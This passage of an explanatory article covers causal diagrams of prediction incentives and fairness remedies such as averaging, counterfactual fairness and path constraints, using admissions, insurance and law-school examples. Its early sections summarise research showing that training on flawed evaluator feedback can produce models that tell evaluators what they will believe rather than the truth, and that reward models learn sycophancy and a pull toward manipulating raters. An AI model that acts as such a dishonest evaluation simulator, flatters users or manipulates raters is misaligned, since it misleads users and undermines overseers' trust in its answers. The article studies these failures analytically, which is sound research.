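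In one of the paper's examples, a model labels code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer also judges the code, and the model scores 1 if its label matches the engineer's verdict and 0 if it doesn't. The engineer's blind spots influence the verdict, and the code's actual correctness affects the score only through that verdict. The diagram has the same shape as the one for medical costs, with correctness replacing need and blind spots replacing access.

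Three kinds of answer can then differ. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct. It is *honest* if it gives the value most probable under the model's own beliefs, which Friedl and colleagues represent as a causal diagram with probabilities attached. A model is an *evaluation simulator* if it gives the answer the evaluator will believe. The rows below are invented cases.

| Code | Model's probability that it is correct | Truthful answer | Honest answer | Evaluation simulator |
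|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 99% | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug | 1% | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Subtle bug that only the engineer misses | 10% | Incorrect | Incorrect | Correct |
| Subtle bug that both miss | 90% | Incorrect | Correct | Correct |

The last row describes an honest mistake. The paper compares it to a football referee who relies on linesmen, who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their rare errors. Honest answers are also truthful if the inputs contain enough information to settle the question and the model is capable enough. Even so, two theorems limit how far developers can get honesty by rewarding correct answers.

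### Evaluators who make predictable mistakes

The theorem on learnable mistakes covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that the model can anticipate. A mistake is learnable if, given the model's inputs, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose that 100 pieces of code use an unusual library, 70 of them contain a bug, and the engineer approves 80. A model that can't tell them apart scores 80 by calling them all correct. Calling them all incorrect is the honest answer, because most have bugs, but it scores only 20.

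Friedl and colleagues prove that when mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable model is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A model is "robustly capable" if it gives the highest-scoring answers in every situation of a given kind, including when the probabilities in its environment shift. Because every optimal model behaves this way, the behavior is incentivized in the sense used for the grade predictor.

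Errors that the model can't predict don't have this effect. If the engineer recorded the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, the most likely verdict would still match the most likely truth, and an honest answer would still score best. A developer who measures only how often evaluators are wrong would not be able to distinguish random errors from predictable ones.

The proof relies on an earlier result to connect what is likely in the world with what the model believes. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that a system that adapts well enough to every shift in its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of that environment. Their result assumes that the best answers change when the environment's probabilities change, and that an answer affects the score only directly, not by altering something else that affects it. Even then, the result holds only for "almost all" environments,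 which excludes special cases where the numbers happen to cancel. No real system is optimal under every shift, so the theorem describes a limit that better training may approach.

### Feedback that is perfect in training

Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes on the training code but would miss subtle bugs in harder code that the model is given later. On the training code, matching the truth and matching the engineer earn the same score, so an honest model and an evaluation simulator both look perfect. They behave differently only on the harder code, where the simulator approves whatever the engineer would have approved, including code with subtle bugs.

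The impossibility theorem concerns training strategies that are indifferent among robustly capable models. A strategy consists of the scoring rule, the choice of training data and the learning algorithm. It is indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce any model that scores best on the training data. Friedl and colleagues prove that such a strategy *may* produce an evaluation simulator whenever the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside the training data. They only have to show that some simulator is optimal in training. They don't rely on the Richens and Everitt result, so this theorem needs fewer assumptions than the one on learnable mistakes.

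This is a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. With perfect feedback, some optimal models are honest and others are not, so training creates no incentive for or against simulating the evaluator. The theorem doesn't give the probability that the wrong kind of model will emerge. Much of the result follows from assuming that training is indifferent between the two kinds, since a process that can't distinguish two models can't guarantee which one it will produce. The result is still useful because it rules out the natural plan of collecting flawless labels on easy questions and trusting the model to be honest about hard ones.

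A solution would have to break one of the assumptions. Two models that give the same answers in training may compute them differently, so examining a model's internals as well as its answers might tell them apart. The learning algorithm might also favour honest models for reasons unrelated to the score, such as simplicity, although it could just as well favour simulators. Developers could add code with deliberately planted subtle bugs to the training data, and score the model on the known answer instead of the engineer's verdict. That would catch a model that simulated this engineer on bugs of this type, but the theorem would apply again to any kind of code on which the new evaluation failed.

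Friedl and colleagues offer no solution and report no experiments. They also assume that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. For a system much more capable than its developers, it may not even be clear which of its internal concepts a question refers to.

### Learning what people prefer

Chatbot developers typically ask people to compare two answers to the same request, and train a reward model to predict which one they will choose. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is an ordinary predictor whose target is a rater's choice. If raters tend to choose the longer answer, a reward model that predicts this is accurate, whether or not the extra length helps anyone.

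*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that this kind of training raised rewards largely by making answers longer. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the full procedure's improvement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. A model can learn these mistakes because an answer's length and its agreement with the user are visible in the text. Both studies used old models, so their figures are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the pressure exists wherever raters have such habits.

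Chatbot training also breaks an assumption of the theorem on learnable mistakes, because a rater reads the answer before judging it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that this creates a directed path from the system's output through the rater's state of mind to the feedback, like the path from posts through opinions to clicks in the recommender example. A system can win approval for a summary that sounds credible but leaves out the main points. Because of this path, it can also score higher by changing the rater. Ward and colleagues derive this incentive from the diagram and don't measure it, and they say it is unclear whether existing systems are manipulative.

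### Raters who differ in ways nobody recorded

Raters also differ, and the reward model's input usually doesn't identify who made each choice. Suppose 60% of raters are laypeople and 40% are doctors, and they compare two answers to a medical question. Answer A is reassuring but wrong, and answer B is correct. On a scale from 0 to 10, laypeople value A at 6 and B at 5, while doctors value A at 0 and B at 10. The average value is 3.6 for A and 7 for B. But a comparison records only which answer a rater preferred, so A wins 60% of the time.

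Most reward models give each answer a number r and assume that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

To match the 60%, r_A has to exceed r_B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The reward model therefore scores the wrong answer higher, because a doctor's strong objection counts the same as a layperson's slight preference.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such unrecorded differences "hidden context". They prove that ordinary preference learning combines raters' views using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Under this rule, adding an option can change which of the existing ones ranks first, even if no rater changes their mind about them. For example, suppose we add an answer C that refuses to help, and laypeople rank the three A, B, C while doctors rank them B,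 C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for a total of 1.2. B wins 40% against A and all of its comparisons with C, for a total of 1.4. B now ranks first, whereas A did before C was added.

In this example, the same mix of people judged every pair, so the reward model has no basis for inferring who rated a particular one. If the developers instead send medical questions mostly to doctors and other questions mostly to laypeople, the topic becomes evidence about the rater. The best predictions then follow the doctors' standards on medical questions and the laypeople's elsewhere. As a result, laypeople's preference for reassuring answers could shape the chatbot's reply to a medical worry that a user mentions while asking about something else.

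## Ways to remove the pressure, and what each leaves in place

A university can drop the high school from its model's inputs, and a hospital can train its model on chronic conditions instead of costs. But developers often have neither an input they can drop nor a better target. The remedies below keep the inputs and the target but change how the model uses them. All of them need records of the sensitive attribute or hidden cause, at least during training.

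### Averaging the attribute out

Under squared error, the best predictor that doesn't receive an attribute A weights each group's average target by a guess, P(a | x). Averaging replaces the guess with weights that are the same for everyone:

prediction for x = Σₐ E[Y | x, a] · p(a)

The developer trains the model with the attribute as an input, so the other inputs don't have to serve as proxies for it. For each new case, the developer runs the model once for every value of the attribute and averages the results, using weights p(a) that are usually the groups' shares of the population. The diagram has an arrow from the attribute to the prediction during training but not during use.

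In the CV example, the reviewers gave men 6 points and women 4, whatever their degree. Averaging over gender with equal weights gives both degrees 5 points, instead of the 5.6 and 4.4 that the model gave without gender. The squared error against the reviewers' scores rises from 0.64 to 1, because the model no longer reproduces any of their prejudice. Measured against the 5 points that each degree deserves, the error falls from 0.36 to zero. In the linear model, averaging removes the extra term γδ from the weight on X and leaves only β.

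In *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed a method of this kind for setting prices and deciding eligibility. It was meant to remove proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than banning contentious inputs, such as zip codes and credit scores, would. In *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) built a theory of insurance premiums around the formula. According to Bayes Business School's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing*, the team found that standard models would overcharge young members of one ethnic minority for motor insurance, compared with prices on which ethnicity had no direct or indirect effect. Prince and Schwarcz suggest that regulators could require models that isolate the predictive power of "non-suspect variables".

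The choice of weights matters to an insurer because premiums have to cover claims. Suppose half the customers are men, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women drive powerful cars. Expected claims are 300 for men with powerful cars and 100 for everyone else, which averages 180 per customer. With equal weights on men and women, the premium is 200 for a powerful car and 100 for any other, so the insurer collects an average of only 150 per customer.

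*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) notes that using different weights can make total premiums match total claims. In this example, men would need a weight of 0.8, which raises the premium for a powerful car to 260. But 80% of drivers of powerful cars are men, so a model that inferred each driver's sex would also set the premium at 260. The insurer would do better to raise both averaged premiums by a fifth, to 240 and 120.

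### Where averaging fails

Averaging over an attribute removes the guess about it, but the predictions can still respond to a change in it. In the grade example, each school's pass rate is the same for both races, so averaging over race leaves the predictions at 0.9 and 0.5. A change of race would still alter the predictions for at least 40% of applicants. Averaging would also preserve any prejudice the CV reviewers had against statistics itself, even if they looked down on the subject because so many women study it.

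Averaging does worse in the red-car example. The best predictor that receives race subtracts it from redness, and averaging replaces each driver's race with the population average. Raising race by 1 then raises the prediction by 1, because nothing cancels the change in redness. When race and aggression are equally variable, dropping race has half that effect, because it gives redness a weight of one half. In that case, the averaged premium is also no more accurate than charging everyone the same amount.

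The two examples differ in their causal structure. In the CV example, the formula gives the average score that reviewers would award if every applicant had the same degree, because gender is the only common cause of the degree and the score. In the red-car example, aggression is another common cause of the input and the target, and averaging over race doesn't adjust for it. *A multi-task network approach* likewise makes the causal justification depend on how claims arise. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes the resulting premium as free of direct and indirect causal effects of the attribute, which is too strong as a general claim.

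Average predictions can also remain unequal between groups. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022), Lindholm and colleagues give an example in which a price free of proxy discrimination fails the three most popular group fairness criteria. The grade example makes this result, which they call puzzling, less surprising. After averaging, the two groups' mean predictions there are still 0.82 and 0.66, because more of one group attended the better school.

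Averaging loses the most accuracy when an input is useful only as a clue to the attribute. The shop that predicted festival spending from dialect would predict 50 for every customer. Averaging also needs an estimate for every combination of inputs and attribute, including combinations nobody has seen. In the German credit data, all the single applicants for car loans were men, so a lender would have to extrapolate to guess how single women repay them. The combinations multiply when there are several protected attributes. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes handling several attributes with a barycentre, a kind of average of probability distributions.

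### Predicting from causes the attribute doesn't influence

A developer who wants to remove the response as well can build predictions only from variables that the attribute doesn't influence. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to do this, each with stronger assumptions than the last. The simplest uses only inputs that the attribute doesn't influence. The other two estimate unobserved causes from the inputs and predict from those estimates.

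Kusner and colleagues' main experiment used records of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted each student's first-year average grade from two inputs, the student's score on the LSAT, an entrance exam, and grades from before law school. They believed that race and sex influenced both inputs, so they could not use the simplest method.

The Fair K model is based on the assumption that a student's knowledge, which is unobserved, influences the LSAT score, earlier grades and first-year grades, and is independent of race and sex. The model estimates each student's knowledge from the records and uses that estimate to predict first-year grades.

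For a second model, Fair Add, the team assumed that LSAT scores and earlier grades are each the sum of a part due to race and sex and a part independent of them. They predicted both results from race and sex alone, subtracted the predictions from the actual results, and used the remainders as inputs. In the red-car example, subtracting the average redness for a driver's race would recover the driver's aggression, up to a constant.

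| Model | What it uses | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, earlier grades, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT, earlier grades | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | Remainders after subtracting the effects of race and sex | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair Add's error is about 5% higher than the full model's. Kusner and colleagues don't give the error for predicting the same grade for everyone, so it is hard to judge how much of the full model's predictive power Fair Add keeps, even though the increase looks small.

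"Counterfactual Fairness" tested fairness by simulation, assuming that the causal model behind Fair K was true, so the results can't show whether that model is right. The simulation regenerated students' results with a different race or sex and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the predictions of both ordinary models, and the unaware model was closer to fair than the full one. Supplying race made the predictor fair in the red-car example, but here race influences the first-year grades themselves, so a model given race reproduces that influence. Changing sex had little effect on either model because the fitted causal model contained only a weak link from sex to earlier grades and LSAT scores.

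Even with the right causal model, an estimated cause can leave some of the response in place. In the grade example with ranks, members of group 1 attended the good school if their rank was below 0.8, and members of group 0 if it was below 0.4. A university that knew the ranks could predict 0.9 for ranks below 0.4 and 0.5 for ranks above 0.8. Half of the people in between attended the good school, so it could predict 0.7 for them. Changing someone's race wouldn't change their rank, so this rule would be counterfactually fair.

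The university doesn't know the ranks, though, so it has to average the rule's predictions over all the ranks that fit an applicant's race and school.

| Group | High school | Possible ranks | Prediction from school | Prediction from estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 0 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Other | 0.8 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0 | Good | 0 to 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 0 | Other | 0.4 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

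Both groups now have the same average prediction, 0.74. The squared error rises by only 6%, from 0.154 to 0.163, compared with 25% if the university removes the high school. But an applicant in group 1 with a rank of 0.5 gets a prediction of 0.80, and would get 0.63 in group 0. A change of race now alters a prediction by at most 0.17, down from 0.4, but it alters every applicant's prediction by at least 0.1. The university also has to ask for each applicant's race, and it gives different predictions to applicants of different races from the same school, which some applicants would reasonably call unfair.

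*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) used the law school data again but compared only Black and White students. Its method adjusts a trained model's predictions to align them across the two races among students with similar estimated ability. Its error was 1.054, compared with 1.086 for Fair K. It scored 0.009 on the paper's measure of unfairness, while a rival method with almost the same error, 1.052, scored 0.088. According to the paper, bias may persist if the estimated ability still carries information about race. With small data sets, the method must also use broad bands of ability, which makes the correction less precise.

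### Constraining effects along chosen paths

Many people object to only some of the ways an attribute can influence a decision. In the Berkeley case, someone might reject a direct effect of gender on admission but accept an effect through the choice of department. Developers can label each path from the attribute to the decision as fair or unfair, then limit the effects along the unfair paths. Some methods constrain these effects during training. Others compute, for each new person, what the prediction would have been if the attribute had been different along the unfair paths only.

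Ashurst and colleagues warn that blocking an effect on one path can move it to another path that the developer has labelled fair. For example, suppose the CV model receives both degree and gender. When trained for accuracy, it copies the reviewers exactly, so gender has a direct effect of 2 points and no effect through the degree.

The developer now forbids the direct effect of gender. The most accurate model that meets this constraint returns to scores of 5.6 and 4.4, just as if it had never received gender. Gender now has an effect of 0.72 points through the degree instead. If the developer only halves the direct effect, part of the effect still moves to that path, and a gap of 0.6 points opens between the degrees.

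An auditor who checked only the direct path would approve the constrained model. Ashurst and colleagues' path-specific introduced effect would reveal the problem, and a developer could also require it not to be positive along the path through the degree. In this example the best model would then give both degrees 5, the same result as averaging. Averaging avoids the shift here because the model still has gender as an input while it learns what a degree is worth, and gender is removed only afterwards. Forbidding the direct effect during training makes the degree useful as a substitute for gender.

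Path constraints also leave in place the difficulty of deciding which paths are fair. In addition, a constraint on an average effect can miss opposite effects on individuals that cancel out. Kusner and colleagues point out that a model could satisfy such a constraint by discriminating strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half.

### Training for stable predictions

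With X-rays, a developer usually can't list the inputs that carry a hospital's marks, let alone draw a path through each one. The developer can instead penalise the model during training whenever its predictions vary with the hospital. This changes the score but not the inputs. The developer needs a record of which hospital each image came from, but only during training.

The hard part is choosing what should stay the same across hospitals. A developer could require the same distribution of predictions at every hospital, either for all patients or only among those with the same diagnosis. The second requirement is separation, with the hospital as the attribute. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) show that the right choice depends on the causal structure. Their goal is a model whose individual predictions would be the same if the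 hidden cause had been different. Developers can't observe such counterfactuals, so the researchers derive the statistical patterns that any model meeting this goal must show.

In an X-ray, the disease causes the relevant part of the image. In the earlier example with hospitals A and B, a model that relies only on the shadow and not on the hospital's marks, as intended, still flags 43% of patients at A and 27% at B, because more of A's patients have the disease. It flags 75% of patients with the disease at each hospital.

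Requiring equal predictions within each diagnosis therefore doesn't penalise this model. Requiring equal predictions overall would, and the model could avoid the penalty by using the marks. For example, it could flag every patient with a shadow at both hospitals, plus 22% of B's patients without one. Both hospitals would then have a flag rate of 43%, but some patients with clear lungs would be flagged because of where they were scanned.

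The answer reverses in some tasks where the inputs cause the target. Suppose a model predicts whether an exam essay will pass, and half the essays at each of two centres are strong. At one centre, students write by hand and lenient examiners pass every essay. At the other, students type and strict examiners pass only the strong essays. The developer wants the model to judge the argument and ignore the handwriting. A model that does so gives high predictions to half the essays at each centre, so the overall distribution of its predictions is the same at both.

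Among the essays that passed, however, only half the handwritten ones are strong, while all the typed ones are. A pass is a common effect of a strong argument and a lenient examiner, so knowing that an essay passed makes each informative about the other. The penalty that suits the X-rays would therefore penalize this model for working as intended. Veitch and colleagues add that when inputs cause the target, the right condition can also depend on whether a common cause or the selection of cases links the hidden cause to the target.

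These conditions are necessary for the goal but don't guarantee it. A model's predictions can have the right distribution in every group and still change for individuals when the hidden cause changes. The method also can't remove the influence of a cause that nobody recorded or that barely varied in the training data.

Making a model more stable lowers its accuracy on the training population. In the X-ray example, the model that used only the shadow did worse on pooled images from hospitals A and B but better at hospital C, so a developer who tested only on pooled images would reject it. In practice, improvements may carry over less reliably than in this example, as Yang and colleagues found when they tested fairness at new hospitals.

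### Two studies of student prediction

Two studies of education seem to give opposite advice on whether a model should receive race as an input. *Towards Equity and Algorithmic Fairness in Student Grade Prediction* (Jiang and Pardos) compared strategies for predicting grades, using 1.97 million course enrolments by 82,309 undergraduates. Including race as an input gave the most accurate results overall and the least fair. *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?* (Jeong, Wu and colleagues, 2022) predicted whether pupils would finish in the top half of a ninth-grade maths test. It found that only methods that used race when making predictions could bring the gaps in error rates close to zero.

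The fairness measures don't explain the disagreement. Jiang and Pardos compared accuracy, true positive rates and true negative rates across racial groups. Jeong and colleagues compared false positive and false negative rates, which are 1 minus the true negative and true positive rates. The studies did differ in their populations, targets and groupings. Jiang and Pardos measured the spread across several groups, while Jeong and colleagues compared White and Asian pupils with Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils.

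A more likely explanation is how the systems used race. Jiang and Pardos added it to the inputs of a model that predicted grades, while the methods that closed the gaps in the other study used it to equalise error rates. In the diagram, both designs have an arrow from race to the prediction, but their scores differ.

Supplying race to a model trained for accuracy can widen the gaps, as a small example shows. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, in which 57% and 38% of pupils finish in the top half. These are the rates for the two groups in Jeong and colleagues' main data set. The only input besides race is a quiz. In each group, 60% of the pupils who will finish in the top half pass it, and 40% of the others do. Without race, the most accurate rule predicts that everyone who passes the quiz will finish in the top half. This rule is right for 60% of pupils overall and correctly identifies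 60% of the top-half pupils in each group.

With race as an input, the most accurate rule treats the first group as before. But in the second group, even a pupil who passes the quiz has only a 48% chance of finishing in the top half, so the rule predicts the bottom half for the whole group. Overall accuracy rises from 60% to 61%, but the share of the second group's top-half pupils that the rule classifies correctly falls from 60% to zero.

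Leaving race out didn't produce equal error rates in the real data. Jeong and colleagues' model was right for 75% of pupils in both groups, but among pupils who finished in the top half, it wrongly predicted a bottom-half finish for 37% of Black, Hispanic and Native American pupils and 21% of White and Asian pupils. Removing the five inputs that revealed most about race, including first language and family income, cut this gap from 16 to 11 percentage points and barely changed accuracy.

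Methods that used race only in training narrowed the gaps further without closing them. They must give the same prediction to pupils with the same inputs, so they can't correct for what those inputs miss about each group. Equalised odds, which adjusts the finished predictions separately for each group, brought the gaps closest to zero but lost considerable accuracy. Reject-option classification, which also uses race at prediction time, reached very small gaps and kept its accuracy competitive.

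Jiang and Pardos got their fairest results from adversarial learning, in which a second network learns to infer the attribute and the main network learns to prevent it. This is consistent with Jeong and colleagues' findings, because the fairest of several strategies can still leave gaps.

Even with demographic data, predictions don't reliably become more accurate. In *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues review studies of student performance in which such data improved predictions, made no difference or made them worse. They suggest that the number of other inputs may explain some of the variation. That fits the formula for the value of a withheld attribute, which shrinks when the other inputs already reveal the attribute or make it irrelevant. Another input can't make an optimal predictor less accurate on its own target, so the worse results probably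 reflect overfitting. Baker and colleagues conclude that schools should generally use demographic data to check models for fairness and leave it out of the inputs. They also argue that a school can do little with a warning based on a pupil's background but can act on one based on attendance. A fairness check can only find a gap between groups, and closing that gap may still require using race.

### Legal limits on using the attribute

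The law may rule out a remedy that works mathematically. *Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2023) explains that EU insurers may not base prices on sex, directly or indirectly. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the EU's data protection regulation restricts collecting data on race, religion and political opinions. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception, letting providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. In the United States, Wang and colleagues note, creditors have to ensure fairness without collecting or using an applicant's race or sex, although mortgage lenders must record both for monitoring. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or set different cut-offs, by race or sex, so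 corrections like equalised odds would be hard to use in hiring. Since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, a university would struggle to defend the rank-based predictor, which treats applicants from the same school differently by race. Averaging is easier to defend because people with the same inputs get the same prediction, but the developer still has to obtain the attribute and train on it.

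## Where the diagram can be wrong

Whatever a diagram leaves out can mislead a developer who uses it to choose a remedy. In the original grade diagram, gender had no effect on grades, so the university only had to worry about race. But suppose that men and women tend to choose different courses, that some courses have more generous markers, and that the predictor's inputs don't include the student's course.

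```
Race ──> High school ──> Education ──> Grade <── Course <── Gender
              │                          │                     │
              v                          v                     │
        Predicted grade ────────────> Accuracy                 │
              ^                                                │
              └────────────────────────────────────────────────┘
```

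A path now runs from gender through course and grade to accuracy, and neither the high school nor the prediction blocks it. Gender is therefore a requisite input, so its arrow into the prediction stays in the minimal reduction. This means a response incentive on gender is possible, which the earlier diagram wrongly ruled out.

In this variant of the example, 90% of applicants from the good high school and 50% of those from the other school still pass. Half the applicants from each school are women, and three quarters of the women but only a quarter of the men choose the generous course. Applicants from the good school pass 95% of the time on that course and 85% of the time on the strict one, compared with 60% and 40% for the other school. The best predictions are now 0.925 for women and 0.875 for men from the good school, and 0.55 and 0.45 from the other. Using gender reduces the squared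 error by less than 1%, from 0.1540 to 0.1526, yet changing an applicant's gender would shift the prediction by 5 percentage points for the good school and 10 for the other.

The university could have caught this mistake by checking its records, because its original diagram implies that men and women from the same school have the same average grade. The records can't reveal some other mistakes, such as the reversed arrow between race and high school, because the diagram fits the data equally well with the arrow in either direction.

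### Why every common cause needs a node

Everitt and colleagues assume independent noise terms, and that assumption fails if something outside the diagram affects two of its variables. The analyst therefore has to draw every common cause as a node.

Suppose family income affects both the school a student attends and the student's grade. For example, suppose everyone in racial group 1 attends the good school, while members of group 0 attend it only if their families are rich. Half of each group is rich. Rich students pass 90% of the time and the rest 50%, and the school itself makes no difference. At the good school, 70% of group 1 pass and 90% of group 0 do, because all its group 0 students are rich. Race therefore helps predict the grade even given the school, which the original diagram ruled out. This happens because school is a common effect of race and income, so conditioning on it opens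 a path between them.

Leaving a cause such as income out of the diagram can make the analysis wrong. Drawing it as a node fixes this, even if the university has no data on anyone's income, because the graphical test uses only the arrows.

This suggests drawing the arrow when in doubt. An extra arrow between features of the world can open paths but can't close any, so a negative result still holds if some of the diagram's arrows turn out not to exist. But an analyst who adds a common cause for every pair of variables will find that almost every input is requisite, and the test will rule out almost nothing. If the doubt is about an arrow's direction, the analyst has to test both versions.

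### Estimating the damage

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) tried to work out how unfair a predictor could be if its causal model had missed a common cause. They also used the law school data. Like Fair Add, their fair predictor uses the remainders of a student's earlier grades and LSAT score, but it also subtracts the part of the LSAT score that the causal model attributes to earlier grades.

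The predictor is fair if those two remainders are unrelated. Kilbertus and colleagues instead suppose that a hidden cause correlates them by a chosen amount. They refit the causal model under that assumption, use it to calculate what each student's results would have been had their race been different, and feed these results into the unchanged predictor. The average squared change in the prediction measures the predictor's unfairness. With more than two inputs, they search for the pattern of correlations, within a chosen limit, that makes the predictor most unfair.

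On the law school data, unfairness jumped at small correlations, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then climbed again. The team suspects that a slight misfit and numerical instability explain the initial jump and the final climb. Unfairness followed a similar pattern in a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service, where the model predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation. In both cases it stayed below the figures for ordinary predictors, but the figures aren't comparable because the researchers measured how far the ordinary predictors' predictions were from the fair predictor's, not how much they would change with race.

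The method also covers only hidden causes that link the inputs to one another. A hidden cause that links race to an input can do more harm. Suppose two racial groups differ by 10 points in their earlier grades, 6 because of race and 4 because of where their families live, which is related to race. A developer who subtracts all 10 points overcorrects, because a change of race would move a student's grade by 6 points but the correction by 10, so the adjusted grade would move 4 points in the opposite direction.

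*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) deals with hidden causes of this second kind. In its example, a model predicts prison sentences, and the data omit the defendant's housing, family background and birthplace. The developer sets a numerical limit on how strong the hidden causes are assumed to be. The method then calculates upper and lower bounds on the effect of race along different paths, and can train a model to keep the worst case small. The bounds are guaranteed only if the hidden causes stay within the assumed limit, which has to come from knowledge of the subject or a rule of thumb.

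Without such a limit, the bounds can become too wide to use. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) sampled many causal models that fit the COMPAS data, allowing for hidden common causes of any strength. The 95% interval for the part of the difference between age groups that comes from common causes ran from −26 to +32 percentage points, so even the direction of that part was unknown.

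The interval for race was narrow, from 23 to 28 points, mostly because the diagram contained no directed path from race to the score. The method therefore had to attribute the whole gap between African-American and other defendants to hidden common causes, and it found COMPAS counterfactually fair with respect to race. Someone who thinks that policing gives Black defendants longer records would draw an arrow from race to prior counts and could reach the opposite conclusion. The paper also describes the 23 to 28 points as the rise in a person's chance of a high score had that person been African-American. That can't be right, because changing race in this diagram would not change the score.

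An auditor who is unsure of the arrows can use many diagrams instead of one. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ diagrams, so Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, used an algorithm to propose diagrams from repeated resamples of the data, then measured fairness under each. In a test on artificial data with two inputs, the results varied much less once the researchers specified that the sensitive attribute comes before the inputs. When they also forbade an arrow from the attribute to one of the inputs, the measured discrimination fell and the uncertainty stayed low. A narrow interval may therefore reflect a firm assumption. The algorithm also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so the method accounts for uncertainty about arrows but not about missing variables. The method in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026)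 requires the developer to know only the arrows between groups of variables. The developer then trains the model against the worst case among the adjustments that those arrows permit.

Data can sometimes refute a claim of fairness even with hidden causes. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) considers the claim that gender affects admission only through the choice of department, while allowing hidden traits to influence both the choice and the decision. It links this claim to inequalities that economists and statisticians use to test instrumental variables. Suppose 70% of all male applicants applied to department X and got in, while 50% of all female applicants applied to X and were rejected. If gender made no direct difference, and men and women had the same mix of hidden traits, X would admit at least 70% of all applicants if they all applied there, and reject at least 50%.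 Those shares add up to more than 100%, so the claim is false. Passing the test doesn't prove the claim, since a biased department's numbers might also satisfy the inequalities.

Methods that don't use a diagram can also rest on bad assumptions. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) tested statistical measures of fairness, which require no diagram, against flawed labels and unrepresentative samples. Measures that compare how often predictions are right were the most fragile. Demographic parity, which compares only how often each group gets a positive prediction, was the most robust.

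### What a positive or negative result means

Even if the diagram is correct, a positive result means only that at least one world that fits the diagram has the incentive, and the university's world may not be one of them. Carey notes that nobody has established how often an incentive exists when the diagram allows it. He suggests that a proof might resemble the one showing that open paths almost always carry information.

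A negative result guarantees that in every world that fits the diagram, at least one optimal predictor doesn't respond to the hidden cause. Other optimal predictors may still respond to it.

Suppose the university's model receives each school's name and also a code that a clerk types in after reading the name. The clerk affects only the code, and the code adds nothing once the name is known, so the check finds no response incentive on the clerk. If the clerk makes no mistakes during training, a predictor that reads only the code is exactly as accurate as one that reads only the name, and training could produce either. If a careless clerk then takes over, the predictor that reads the code will give some applicants the prediction for the wrong school, while the one that reads the name will be unaffected. The check is correct that the model has no incentive to depend on the clerk, but it doesn't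 rule out a trained model that does. Deleting the code from the inputs would prevent this dependence.

Neither result measures an incentive's strength. Carey therefore thinks the graphical criteria are most useful to someone who knows which variables influence which, but not by how much. An analyst with plenty of experimental data could often measure a system's fairness directly and wouldn't need the criteria, while one who knew too little about the causes couldn't draw the diagram. Everitt and colleagues add that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram.

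### From incentives to trained models

The theorems concern optimal predictors, and no trained model is exactly optimal. Ashurst and colleagues consider only optimal predictors because an arbitrary predictor can widen a gap between groups in almost any setting.

With little training data, a model can learn to use an input that is useless. Suppose the original grade diagram is right, so gender is useless, and the university trains its model on 100 women and 100 men from the weaker school, where the true pass rate is 50% for both. By chance alone, the pass rates in the sample can easily differ by 7 percentage points, which is the standard error of the difference. A model that learns this gap will treat men and women almost as differently as it would with the generous course, where gender was useful and the true gap was 10 points. It will fit the training data slightly better than a model that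 ignores gender, but on average it will do slightly worse on new applicants. Small samples can also hide a real incentive, because an input that reduces the error by less than 1% is easy to miss.

More data reduces both problems. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. This supports the usual defence of the optimality assumption, that more capable systems come closer to satisfying it. But capability doesn't determine which of several equally good predictors a system learns, so a perfect learner could still end up reading the clerk's code.

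Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem offers further support. If it applies, a very robust system would represent the causes in the diagram and not just the correlations between them. But Carey notes that real systems are less robust than that, and that a system with a causal model may store it across millions of weights, where its designers can't easily read it.

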